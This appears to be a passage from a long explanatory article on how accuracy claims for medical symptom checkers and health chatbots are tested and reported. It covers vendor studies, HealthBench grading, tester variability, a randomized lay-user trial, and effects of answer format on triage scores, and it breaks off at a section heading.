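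The accompanying paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), describes testing the AI on two small sets of preparation material, not on the exam itself. Fifteen questions in the style of the written knowledge test came from the Royal College of General Practitioners' self-test website, and the system received all the information at once. Another 36 cases came from revision books for the clinical skills exam. For these, the researchers entered the main complaint and gave further details only when the system asked for them.

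The system put the right condition among its first three suggestions in 13 of the 15 questions (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 cases (75.0%). The average of those two percentages is 81%. Weighting all 51 questions and cases equally gives 40 correct, or 78%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 88%. That range includes the 72% pass mark, so the test couldn't show that the system's true score was above it.

The 72% benchmark is a bigger problem than the sample size. It is a pass mark, the lowest score that passes, so it doesn't show how well doctors do. It also applies to the whole exam, and Razzaki and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the diagnostic part. Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, added that exam candidates presumably had to name one diagnosis, while Babylon's system got credit if any of its three was correct.

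### One study, many percentages

The exam questions were secondary to the main experiment, in which seven GPs and Babylon's system took medical histories from other GPs playing patients from 100 vignettes. Some of the GPs playing patients worked for Babylon. Every vignette described a condition that the system already covered, which ruled out skin disease, pregnancy and childhood illness. The doctors had to pick their diagnoses from the system's own list. Babylon had not yet released the version it tested, so the results did not describe the app that people could download at the time.

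The paper offers a wide choice of percentages:

| What the percentage measures | Babylon | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right condition anywhere on the list, 100 vignettes | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| The same, weighted by how common each condition is | 97.9% | 85.3% |
| Right condition first, 30 of the 2015 vignettes | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| Right condition in the first three, same 30 | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| Safe triage, according to the main judge | 97.0% | 93.1% |
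| Safe triage, according to three in-house GPs | 81.0% to 90.0% | 75.3% to 89.2% |
| Right condition in the first three, 51 exam-style cases | 78.4% | Not tested |

Babylon's statement to the press, printed below Finnikin's *Babylon's 'chatbot' claims were no more than clever PR*, gave the exam score and three other figures: 80% accuracy, 98% accuracy on the conditions that GPs see most often, and 97% safety. The 98% is a weighted result, and Razzaki and colleagues had warned that weighting made the results highly sensitive to a few vignettes. Weighting lowered one doctor's score from 80.9% to 52.0%, probably because that doctor had missed a single very common condition.

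Babylon's 97% safety score depends on who judged the answers. The main judge was an American emergency physician, Benjamin White, who decided which levels of urgency were acceptable for each vignette. When three of Babylon's own GPs did the same, the system's score fell to between 81% and 90%. The scores of the doctors it was compared with also fell, so Babylon stayed slightly ahead on safety whoever judged. An outsider was the right choice for main judge, although the acknowledgements also list White among the people who helped write the vignettes.

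The researchers used 30 of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 study and left out the rest as beyond the system's scope. If the missing 15 counted as failures, the top-3 score would drop from 96.7% to 64%. Coiera objected that the doctors could not likewise skip cases they were bad at. Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, answered that the 2015 study had also counted only the relevant cases for each tool. He was right, but the 2015 researchers left out about 10% of the possible pairings of tool and case, while Babylon left out a third of the cases.

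Coiera also noticed that one participant, Doctor B, did far worse than the other six. Without Doctor B, the doctors' averages beat Babylon's on every diagnostic measure in the main experiment. Johri replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who saw real patients, and that the system still performed much like two of the other doctors. Dropping the worst doctor after seeing the results is a kind of selective reporting. But if one doctor out of seven can reverse the comparison, the study is too small to show who was better. The paper also included no statistical test of the difference.

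### The objections and what became of Babylon

The Royal College of General Practitioners rejected the claim at once. "No app or algorithm will be able to do what a GP does," its vice chair, Martin Marshall, told reporters. No exam score could confirm or refute that prediction about all future software. Marshall also made a narrower, stronger argument that an app can pass an automated knowledge test, but real cases don't always have clear-cut answers.

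Finnikin, a GP and researcher, complained that Babylon had formatted the paper like a journal article even though no journal had reviewed it. Babylon replied that researchers commonly share early findings, and promised a larger peer-reviewed study later that year.

In November 2018 *The Lancet* published *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter by Fraser, Coiera and Wong. They credited Babylon with describing its system in fair detail and thought the system might be somewhat better than the average symptom checker. But they found no convincing evidence that it could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and saw "a possibility that it might perform significantly worse". One of their concerns was that doctors, not ordinary users, had entered the data.

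Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018) printed Johri's reply in full. Johri called the study a pilot and said Babylon had not intended to claim that its AI could beat doctors in natural settings. The paper is cautious and calls for larger studies with real patients, but the publicity was less cautious. In June, The Star's *Feeling poorly?* had reported Babylon's claim that its technology outperformed most physicians in tests.

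Undark later found that Babylon, by then worth more than $2 billion, still had no randomized trials of its symptom checker. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford co-author of the 2018 paper, called the work "great for an internal validation study" but said she would not have considered bringing the AI into a medical practice on that basis alone. British regulators had also reprimanded Babylon for misleading advertising. The company kept growing and covered 4.3 million people in 2021, according to Wallace and colleagues. Digital Health, citing Forbes, reported that it eventually filed for bankruptcy for two of its American subsidiaries.

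### Ada's comparison of eight apps

The 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues shows how much better a vendor's test can be. Ada Health paid for it, and all but one of the researchers had worked for the company, held a contract with it or owned a stake in it. Ada's app put the right condition among its first three suggestions for 70.5% of the 200 vignettes, the highest score of any app tested. Buoy came second with 43.0%, and the GPs averaged 82.1%.

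Ada's staff gave up control at several points where Babylon's had kept it:

- Three outside GPs reviewed the vignettes and settled the correct diagnoses. A separate panel of three set the correct urgency.
- Eight doctors who had never worked for Ada entered the cases. The researchers assigned cases and apps to them at random.
- These doctors saved screenshots of the results, which the team checked against the spreadsheet.
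- An academic at University College London reviewed the plan of the study, and later a draft of the paper.

The researchers also kept the cases that some apps declined. Chance can't explain a lead of 27.5 points on 200 cases.

The safeguards leave some room for bias. Two Ada employees and a consultant under contract to the company helped write the vignettes. The researchers accept that this could have made the wording easier for apps to process than a real patient's. People who know Ada's questions about headaches may unintentionally describe headaches in a way that suits the app. Four of the seven GPs in the comparison had once worked for Ada's telehealth service. The team chose the eight apps without a systematic procedure, though it included the most widely used ones.

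The study's vignettes came from two sources, which allows a partial check on whether their wording favored Ada. About a third came from real calls to a British telephone advice line, and Ada's team wrote the rest. Ada did substantially better on the cases its team wrote, but so did the GPs, whose top-3 accuracy was 11.7 points higher on them. This suggests that those cases were simply easier. One rival, Mediktor, did moderately better on the telephone cases by most measures, so the mix probably widened Ada's lead over that app. The researchers report that their overall conclusions hold for both groups of cases.

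Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because the vignettes are private and a board at Ada decides who may see them. This keeps developers from training on the cases, but it also lets Ada control access to the evidence about its competitors.

A reader should also check the press release against the paper. Ada Health's release, *Digital health* (2020), said that the other apps averaged 38% accuracy, but that figure includes Ada. The other seven average 33%. The release also gave K Health a safety score of 87.3%, while the paper gives 81.3%. Both errors made Ada's rivals look better, so they were evidently accidental.

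### The same apps in other hands

Other tests also rank Ada well, but they give less support for the size of its lead. Ada was among the few apps that identified emergencies better than the median layperson in a 2020 test by Schmieding and colleagues. Gilbert and colleagues cite a test on 45 ear, nose and throat vignettes that ranked Ada second of 24 apps, and two small magazine tests whose results were broadly similar to their own. In one of the magazine tests, for *Wired UK* in 2017, Babylon did worst at identifying common illnesses, according to *Undark*. Fraser, who helped run the *Wired UK* test, later wrote the *Lancet* letter about Babylon with Coiera and Wong, and was the only researcher on Ada's study without financial ties to Ada.

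The other magazine test came from Pulse, a publication for British GPs. Ada told the magazine that the experiment had "confirmed almost 90% accuracy". Ada's own, much larger study later found 70.5% accuracy for the first three suggestions.

Competing apps often scored lower in Ada's study than in other studies. WebMD's top-1 accuracy was lower there than in any of the four other vignette studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed. Mediktor's top-3 score was 36.0%, compared with 75.4% in a Spanish emergency department. The Spanish study counted only patients whose diagnosis Mediktor covered, and Gilbert and colleagues recalculated its result as 63.0% for all patients. The gaps could be due to easier cases in the other studies or to vignettes that happened to suit Ada, but outsiders can't determine the cause without access to the vignettes.

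Babylon's accuracy results vary the most. Its top-3 accuracy was 96.7% in its own test on the 2015 vignettes, about 62% on the cases it answered in Ada's study, and 32.0% on all of Ada's cases. The two studies used different versions of the app and different cases, but a buyer who saw only Babylon's test in 2018 would have expected near-perfect accuracy.

### HealthBench, a test that a vendor wrote

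In 2025, OpenAI published a benchmark called HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a layperson or health professional. *Medmarks* (2026), which reuses the test in a larger suite, notes that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

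Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of things a good reply should or shouldn't contain, with points attached. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about medication and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. A reply that tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance, but doesn't ask about medication and recommends the drug, earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of 20, or 30%.

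Grading replies this way would take a person months, so OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models being tested. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, both since replaced, were outscoring physicians who wrote their own replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. As with many vendor tests, the result is weakened because the same company designed the test, supplied the grader and made the winning models. The scoring may also favor long replies that touch on every item, which models produce more readily than doctors do.

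HealthBench stands out because OpenAI published the conversations, rubrics and code, along with a large set of physicians' grades. Others can therefore check the claims, and several have done so.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, and reported a score of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the calculation on a sample of 3,000 graded replies and got 0.707, which supports OpenAI's claim.

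But two graders can both agree reasonably well with physicians and still give scores that differ by more than the gap between competing products. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B, a model from Google, as the grader. Gemma agreed with the physicians (0.698) slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.672). Yet it graded an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had on the full test, 11.6 points higher on a subset of hard conversations, and 6.4 points lower on a subset built around criteria that several physicians had validated. A HealthBench score therefore means little without the grader's name, and scores from different graders aren't comparable.

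*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well graders notice mistakes. The researchers took replies by o3, had another model insert errors, and asked three graders which version of each reply scored higher. The graders all agreed on only 37.7% of the pairs, and each grader's most common verdict was a tie. An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain a false statement that the rubric's author didn't foresee.

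Researchers have also criticized the rubrics. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an AI judge to examine a companion test, HealthBench Professional. The judge flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or too rigid and 29.6% as combining several requirements, but the researchers warn that such rates can vary strongly with the judge used. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians gave some items more weight than others without stating their reasons or linking the weights to medical evidence. *GAPS* was promoting a rival benchmark, but anyone can check this objection against the published rubrics.

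Because HealthBench is public, models may also be trained on its test material, which could inflate their scores. Outsiders can't use it to learn how ChatGPT's real users fare, because most of its conversations are synthetic and none is linked to a confirmed outcome.

### A skin scanner with "over 97% accuracy"

Many apps on sale offer nothing that can be checked as easily. In early 2026 Reuters investigated AI health apps in a report that Nation.Africa ran as *AI-powered apps and bots are barging into medicine*. One app, AI Dermatologist: Skin Scanner, claimed more than 940,000 users, "over 97% accuracy" and the same accuracy as a professional dermatologist.

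But users told Reuters that the app's results had contradicted their doctors. One photographed a small growth seven times, and six of the results put the risk of cancer at 75% to 95%, but a dermatologist saw no reason for a biopsy. Another user uploaded photos of a melanoma that doctors had already diagnosed and removed, and the app classified it as benign. Reuters didn't confirm these accounts independently, and the developer, a Lithuanian company named Acina, said it couldn't verify them.

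Complaints like these can't disprove the 97% figure, because an app that was right 97% of the time would still give about 28,000 wrong results if 940,000 people each scanned one mole. But the claim can't be assessed without the number of lesions, the share that were cancerous, and separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Acina told Reuters that board-certified dermatologists had selected and validated its datasets, but validating the data behind the app's models doesn't establish how the finished app performs on a user's own photos.

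Apple's guidelines for developers require medical apps to "clearly disclose data and methodology to support accuracy claims". Apple removed AI Dermatologist from its store after Reuters asked about it, partly because of the number of complaints, then briefly reinstated it and removed it again. Acina, which appealed, said Apple removed the app the second time because it lacked regulatory clearance, so the case doesn't show whether Apple enforces its disclosure rule.

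Google also removed the app but let it return after Acina made clearer that it isn't a medical device and doesn't provide diagnoses. Google's policy requires regulatory proof or a disclaimer. A disclaimer is a warning to users not to rely on the app, and it adds no evidence for the accuracy figure.

Apple also removed Eureka Health: AI Doctor after Reuters' inquiry. In the App Store listing, the developer stated that the app did not diagnose or treat disease, but on a website it invited people to "Become your own doctor" and promised an AI that "doesn't just diagnose". Finding out what a company claims for its app therefore requires reading its advertising as well as its store listing.

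### The evidence standard in the melanoma cases

A disclaimer may not be enough to satisfy advertising law. In February 2015 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced cases against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole, and the apps rated its melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC charged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could do this, especially for early melanoma. MelApp's marketer had also claimed that the app's accuracy was scientifically proven, according to the FTC's announcement of the final order.

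The settlements barred the companies from claiming that an app detects or diagnoses melanoma unless they have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" from human clinical testing of the device. A test on archived photographs, however large, wouldn't meet that standard. MelApp's company had to pay only $17,963, and the first Mole Detective defendants $3,930. The FTC reported that the last Mole Detective defendant settled later, and that the head of its consumer protection bureau said staff had found no scientific evidence that the app could accurately assess melanoma risk.

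The commissioners voted 4–1. Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because she read the advertisements as claiming less than the majority thought, and so would have required less evidence, according to Retail Consumer Products Law (2015). Her dissent matters for current apps because their makers often describe them as offering information or a "preliminary analysis", and a vendor needs less proof if a regulator reads that as a modest claim. The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but the agency took the position that every app developer must have scientific evidence for its health claims.

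### The case for vendor studies

Vendors' tests deserve attention because vendors know which version was running on which day and hold records of real use that no university has. They also pay for work that nobody else will fund. Ada's study, for example, needed more than 20 doctors besides the research team to review, enter and answer the cases. Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO and Google's test of SymptomAI are also vendor studies.

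Vendor funding alone doesn't guarantee a favourable result. Healthily funded the study by El-Osta and colleagues but had no role in its design or analysis, and Healthily's app did no better overall than advising everyone to see a GP.

A vendor can make its own figures more credible by preregistering the test, which means publishing a dated plan before anyone sees a result. The plan names the app version, the number of cases, the main metric and how unanswered cases will be treated. A reader can then check whether the advertised metric was the planned one. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that review medical research, similarly sets aside 52 answers for physicians to grade and fixes the analysis before any grades exist. A vendor can still plan an easy test, or register several tests and advertise only one, but the others would be on record.

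Using outside cases that the developers haven't seen prevents a vendor from choosing easy cases or tuning its app to the test. Publishing the data lets anyone recalculate the results with a different denominator or scoring rule, as outsiders have done with HealthBench. Once cases are published, however, developers can soon see them before later tests. One solution is to publish every answer and score from a finished test and write new cases for the next one. Another is to have a neutral body keep the cases and run the tests. In 2020 Gilbert and colleagues reported that several of the app makers in their study were working on such a benchmark with the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, using cases that independent curators would choose.

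## Who enters the symptoms and how the answer is read

An app's accuracy score can depend on who enters the symptoms and who interprets the answer, and in most published tests neither person is a patient.

### The person at the keyboard

Suppose a vignette mentions a cough but doesn't specify whether it is dry or brings up phlegm, and the app asks which. A doctor who recognizes pneumonia will picture a typical patient and choose phlegm, which helps the app reach the right diagnosis, while a layperson may only guess.

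The seven physicians who entered the Swedish cases in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* probably had this advantage. The researchers acknowledge that physicians are more likely to fill in missing details correctly and may understand the app's terms better. Patients might not get the 91% accuracy that the physicians did. Schmieding and colleagues cite a study in which laypeople entered information into symptom checkers inconsistently, and they warn that vignette tests may therefore overestimate accuracy.

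Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, measured how much the result depends on who enters the symptoms. The study, from Healthily, used 114 of the 139 vignettes on which El-Osta and colleagues had tested the company's app. Three laypeople entered every vignette under each of three sets of instructions. In the first round, they chose the patient's main complaint themselves. In the second, doctors chose it for them. In the third, they also had to decline any symptom that the vignette didn't mention.

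| Instructions | All three testers got the same top diagnosis | All three got the same triage advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 32% | 42% |
| Main complaint fixed | 54% | 60% |
| Main complaint fixed, unmentioned symptoms declined | 64% | 64% |

When testers could choose freely, they all picked the same main complaint for only 21 of the 114 vignettes, even when synonyms counted as the same. For 53 vignettes, no two testers agreed. When the testers repeated the first round about six months later, each got the same top diagnosis as before in only about half the cases, though changes to the app could explain some of this.

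Under the strictest instructions, the app's first diagnosis was correct for 43.9%, 50.9% or 57.0% of the vignettes, depending on which of the three testers used it. The app, the cases and the answer key were the same, so the 13-point spread came from the testers. A company that had hired only one tester could have published any of these figures.

Even with stricter instructions, all three testers entered the case exactly as written for only 35 of the 114 vignettes. Some of the deviations were testers' mistakes, and others came from problems with the app or the vignette. One vignette mentioned several sexual partners but not whether the patient had used protection, and all three testers told the app that the sex was unprotected.

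When Meczner and colleagues corrected for unfaithful entries, accuracy was 56.1%, up from an average of 50.6% across the three testers. The corrected figure is better for judging the app's medical logic. The uncorrected figure also reflects the testers' mistakes in entering symptoms. Real users make such mistakes too, though the researchers suspect that people make more of them with an invented patient than with their own symptoms.

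Kopka and Feufel recommend that at least two people enter every case, choose "not sure" when the vignette doesn't give the answer, and pool their results by majority vote. If two testers are told to seek emergency care and one is told to stay home, the pooled advice is emergency care. They cite Meczner and colleagues in support of majority voting, but that study didn't test it. It counted a case as correct if any tester got the right answer, as the RepVig test did, and this raised accuracy from 50.6% to 63.2%.

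A majority vote is fairer because a single lucky entry can't decide the result, but it doesn't measure how often one person using the app once would get the right advice. If three testers each independently have a 70% chance of getting the right advice on a case, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If that chance is 30%, the figure drops to 22%. A study that reports a pooled score should also give each tester's score.

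### What happened when 1,298 people asked a chatbot

The largest test of how well laypeople use medical chatbots is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The study randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site.

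Each participant got one or two of ten scenarios and acted as the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors had listed the conditions they would consider, and a participant's conditions counted as correct if they included at least one that any of the four had listed. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

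They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a human user:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models, or a success rate of no more than about 48%.

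The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's choices did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of the chatbot users. Overall, participants chose correctly in 43% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. Both chatbot users and the control group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

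Comparison with the control group shows that these chatbots gave no detectable benefit over what people already did at home, and that chatbot users were worse at identifying what might be wrong. Without a control group, readers might credit the chatbots for the correct answers that their users gave. A vendor's accuracy figure, however carefully measured, can't show whether people do better with the chatbot than without it.

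The drop from 95% to below 35% probably overstates how much worse people did with the models than the models did alone. An answer needed only one matching condition to count as correct, and participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists five has more chances to match. Triage accuracy is a fairer comparison because people and models both had to choose one level of care. It dropped much less, and for Llama 3 the drop wasn't statistically significant.

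Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people "struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). This fits the results for naming conditions, but for triage the models were wrong almost half the time even when given the whole scenario.

### Where the information got lost

The table suggests that information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, which suggests that users left out details. Even when a model mentioned one, users often didn't include it in their final answer.

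To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to reply.

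The models made mistakes too. Two gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Two others focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a user in Britain.

Two participants with the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the first participant's message, which described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The second described the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care.

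Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but the messages were not medically equivalent. Sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, the condition behind the scenario. The first reply was still dangerous, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list.

Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. One participant said they followed the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

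A smaller experiment supports this conclusion. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models, while the laypeople rated all three favorably and similarly. Ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, are too few to represent the public, but the result suggests that high user satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy.

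### What the experiment can't settle

Bean and colleagues preregistered their study and randomized the participants, so the comparison between the groups is sound for these ten scenarios, but the size of the effect might differ for other illnesses. The participants were also acting, and someone in real pain may describe it better than someone reading about it, or panic and describe it worse.

The conversations also took place between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. According to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 by October 2026. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and live participants, so the 34.5% should not be quoted as a figure for today's chatbots. Newer models might lose less information if they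 ask better questions, and Google's SymptomAI has tried interviewing real users this way.

Using simulated patients instead of human participants would make repeats far cheaper, but when Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulations didn't predict the human results. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. It chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better than the human participants on both counts. The simulated patients were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. People were only slightly better at choosing the level of care in scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients, and no better at naming conditions.

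Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well users would do. The researchers picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a test drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

Some newer tests rely on simulated patients. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a test from Amazon, had ten models converse with them in 1,200 scenarios. The share of conversations that met its standard for triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. This is good evidence that stronger models handle such conversations better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with a real person who forgets to mention where it hurts.

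### A letter or a sentence

Someone also has to turn the app's reply into a score. This is simple when the app offers three fixed levels of care, but a chatbot writes paragraphs, so researchers either restrict it to a list of options or interpret what it wrote.

The ChatGPT Health study, whose headline figure was 52% under-triage, required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The prompt also told it to use only the information in the message and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies to find out how much these instructions affected the results.

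In the first study, the researchers gave five models an asthma emergency case they had written themselves. Each model answered 25 times by choosing one of the four letters and 25 times in its own words. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
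| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models nearly always failed when they had to pick a lettered option, but they always gave the right advice when they answered in their own words. The runs covered only one patient, but they show that changing the answer format alone can move a model's score on a case from 0% to 100%.

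Across all 17 scenarios in the first study, the models scored 70.1% with patient-style messages and free answers, and 63.6% under exam-style conditions. An early version of the paper therefore concluded that the format, "not model capability", caused the failures.

### The second study changed the conclusion

The first study had weaknesses. Language models wrote its scenarios under a physician's direction, and the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis was much more obviously ill than the one in the original study. The comparison also changed several things at once, including the instructions, the answer format and sometimes the amount of information.

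In the second study, the team tested six models on the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, using four formats that all contained the same medical facts. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it. A physician then checked the rewrites and rejected eight that had changed the urgency or the content.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
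|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with its exam-style instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without those instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free-text answers did slightly worse than answers restricted to a letter choice. When the symptoms were worded as a patient would describe them, requiring a letter gave the best overall accuracy of any format and allowing free text gave the worst. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format.

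Fraile Navarro and colleagues accepted that their first claim didn't hold in general. They changed the title from "not model capability" to "not only model capability" and replaced "drives triage failure" with "shapes measured triage failure". They also noted that because the models wrote a fresh reply in each format of the new design, a different score may reflect a change in the advice, the scoring, or both.

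The emergency figures still come from the two patients behind the original 52%, so they are useful only for comparing formats.

### Why "be seen today" counted as a miss

A typical free-text reply to the patient with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, getting seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. This reply counted as C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours), but the answer key required D (go to the emergency department now).

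Part of the reason is that the scoring rule counted only the main recommendation, which was to be seen that day, and ignored the conditional advice. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the nearest fit below D was C, even though C allows the patient to wait until tomorrow or the day after. Every free-text reply that counted as under-triage on the four emergency vignettes was graded C. When the models got the same message about the diabetic patient and had to pick a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

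About 60% of the free-text replies gave conditional advice like this, in which the next step depended on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. In ordinary use the patient would answer and the advice might change, but the test ended after one reply.

Whether such a reply is safe depends on the reader. A patient who checks the readings and follows the whole plan will get to hospital in time, but one who remembers only "get seen today" may book an afternoon appointment instead. Participants in Bean's study often failed to use correct suggestions, so it would be rash to assume that every patient will follow every condition. A fair score would place the advice between a two-day wait and an emergency referral.

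A better scale reduces the problem. The respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues had a separate level for urgent same-day care. Its reviewers also graded only the advice that applied to the symptoms in the question, ignoring any that depended on symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned.

The format explains only some of the poor results. For the asthma patient without test results, the models did badly in all four formats, recommending the emergency department in at most a third of the runs. Either the models share a real weakness or the disputed answer key is too strict for that patient.

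### When a language model is the judge

Two of the models under test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text replies in the second study. They disagreed on 11.5% of the replies to patient-style messages, and these disagreements mattered most where there were few cases.

Two judges graded the six replies about the diabetic patient without test results when the prompt used the original wording without the exam instructions. One judge thought one reply recommended the emergency department, and the other thought five did. Across all four emergency vignettes in that format, the under-triage rate is 46% by one judge's grades and 25% by the other's. The published 35% is the average of the two.

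A physician then graded 24 replies without seeing the judges' grades. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many hard cases, and the two judges agreed on only 13. In a second look at 15 disputed replies, the physician agreed with at least one judge every time about what the reply literally recommended. But the physician's view of the appropriate level of care matched the answer key for only six. Much of the apparent grading error was therefore disagreement with the key, though one physician and a few hard cases can't establish whether the physician or the key was right.

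Developers often report how well automated judges agree with clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench*, a panel of language models scored conversations from 1 to 5, and its "adjacent agreement" with clinicians was 79% to 93%. This measure normally counts scores one point apart as agreeing. That may be good enough for rating how helpful a conversation was, but on a triage scale, one level can be the difference between an ambulance and an appointment. A study that uses automated judges for triage should therefore report exact agreement and show the result for each judge separately.

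### Are tidy vignettes a best case?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their test was, if anything, too easy for ChatGPT Health. Bean and colleagues had found that real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies even with complete information, so it was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages people actually write.

Some of the evidence supports this. Bean's participants left out important details, and all three models named relevant conditions less often when talking with them than when working alone. More information also helped ChatGPT Health overall. On the vignettes with a single correct answer, it was 77.9% accurate with test results and other objective data, which most people at home don't have, and 54.6% accurate with symptoms and history alone.

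The argument is weaker for emergencies, the cases the 52% figure covers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 18 of 32 emergency responses with objective data and 15 of 32 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that removing information makes under-triage worse. The diabetic patient fared better without the test results, apparently because mildly abnormal numbers led the model to rate the case as less urgent.

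Another problem with the argument is that the prompt was artificial too, not just the tidy vignette. It banned questions and required a letter as the answer, and either restriction could have made the product look worse than it is in a conversation. Clinical wording is also not necessarily the easiest for a model to understand. When required to answer with a letter, Fraile Navarro's six models scored slightly higher on the patient-style rewrites than on the originals.

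Tidy vignettes are therefore probably a best case for naming the illness, but nobody has shown that they are a best case for triage, so the 52% can't be treated as a minimum for real use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose an experiment to find out, which they call the most important one missing from the field. Testers would let the chatbot ask questions, give it prewritten answers, and score only its final advice.

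### The same question twice

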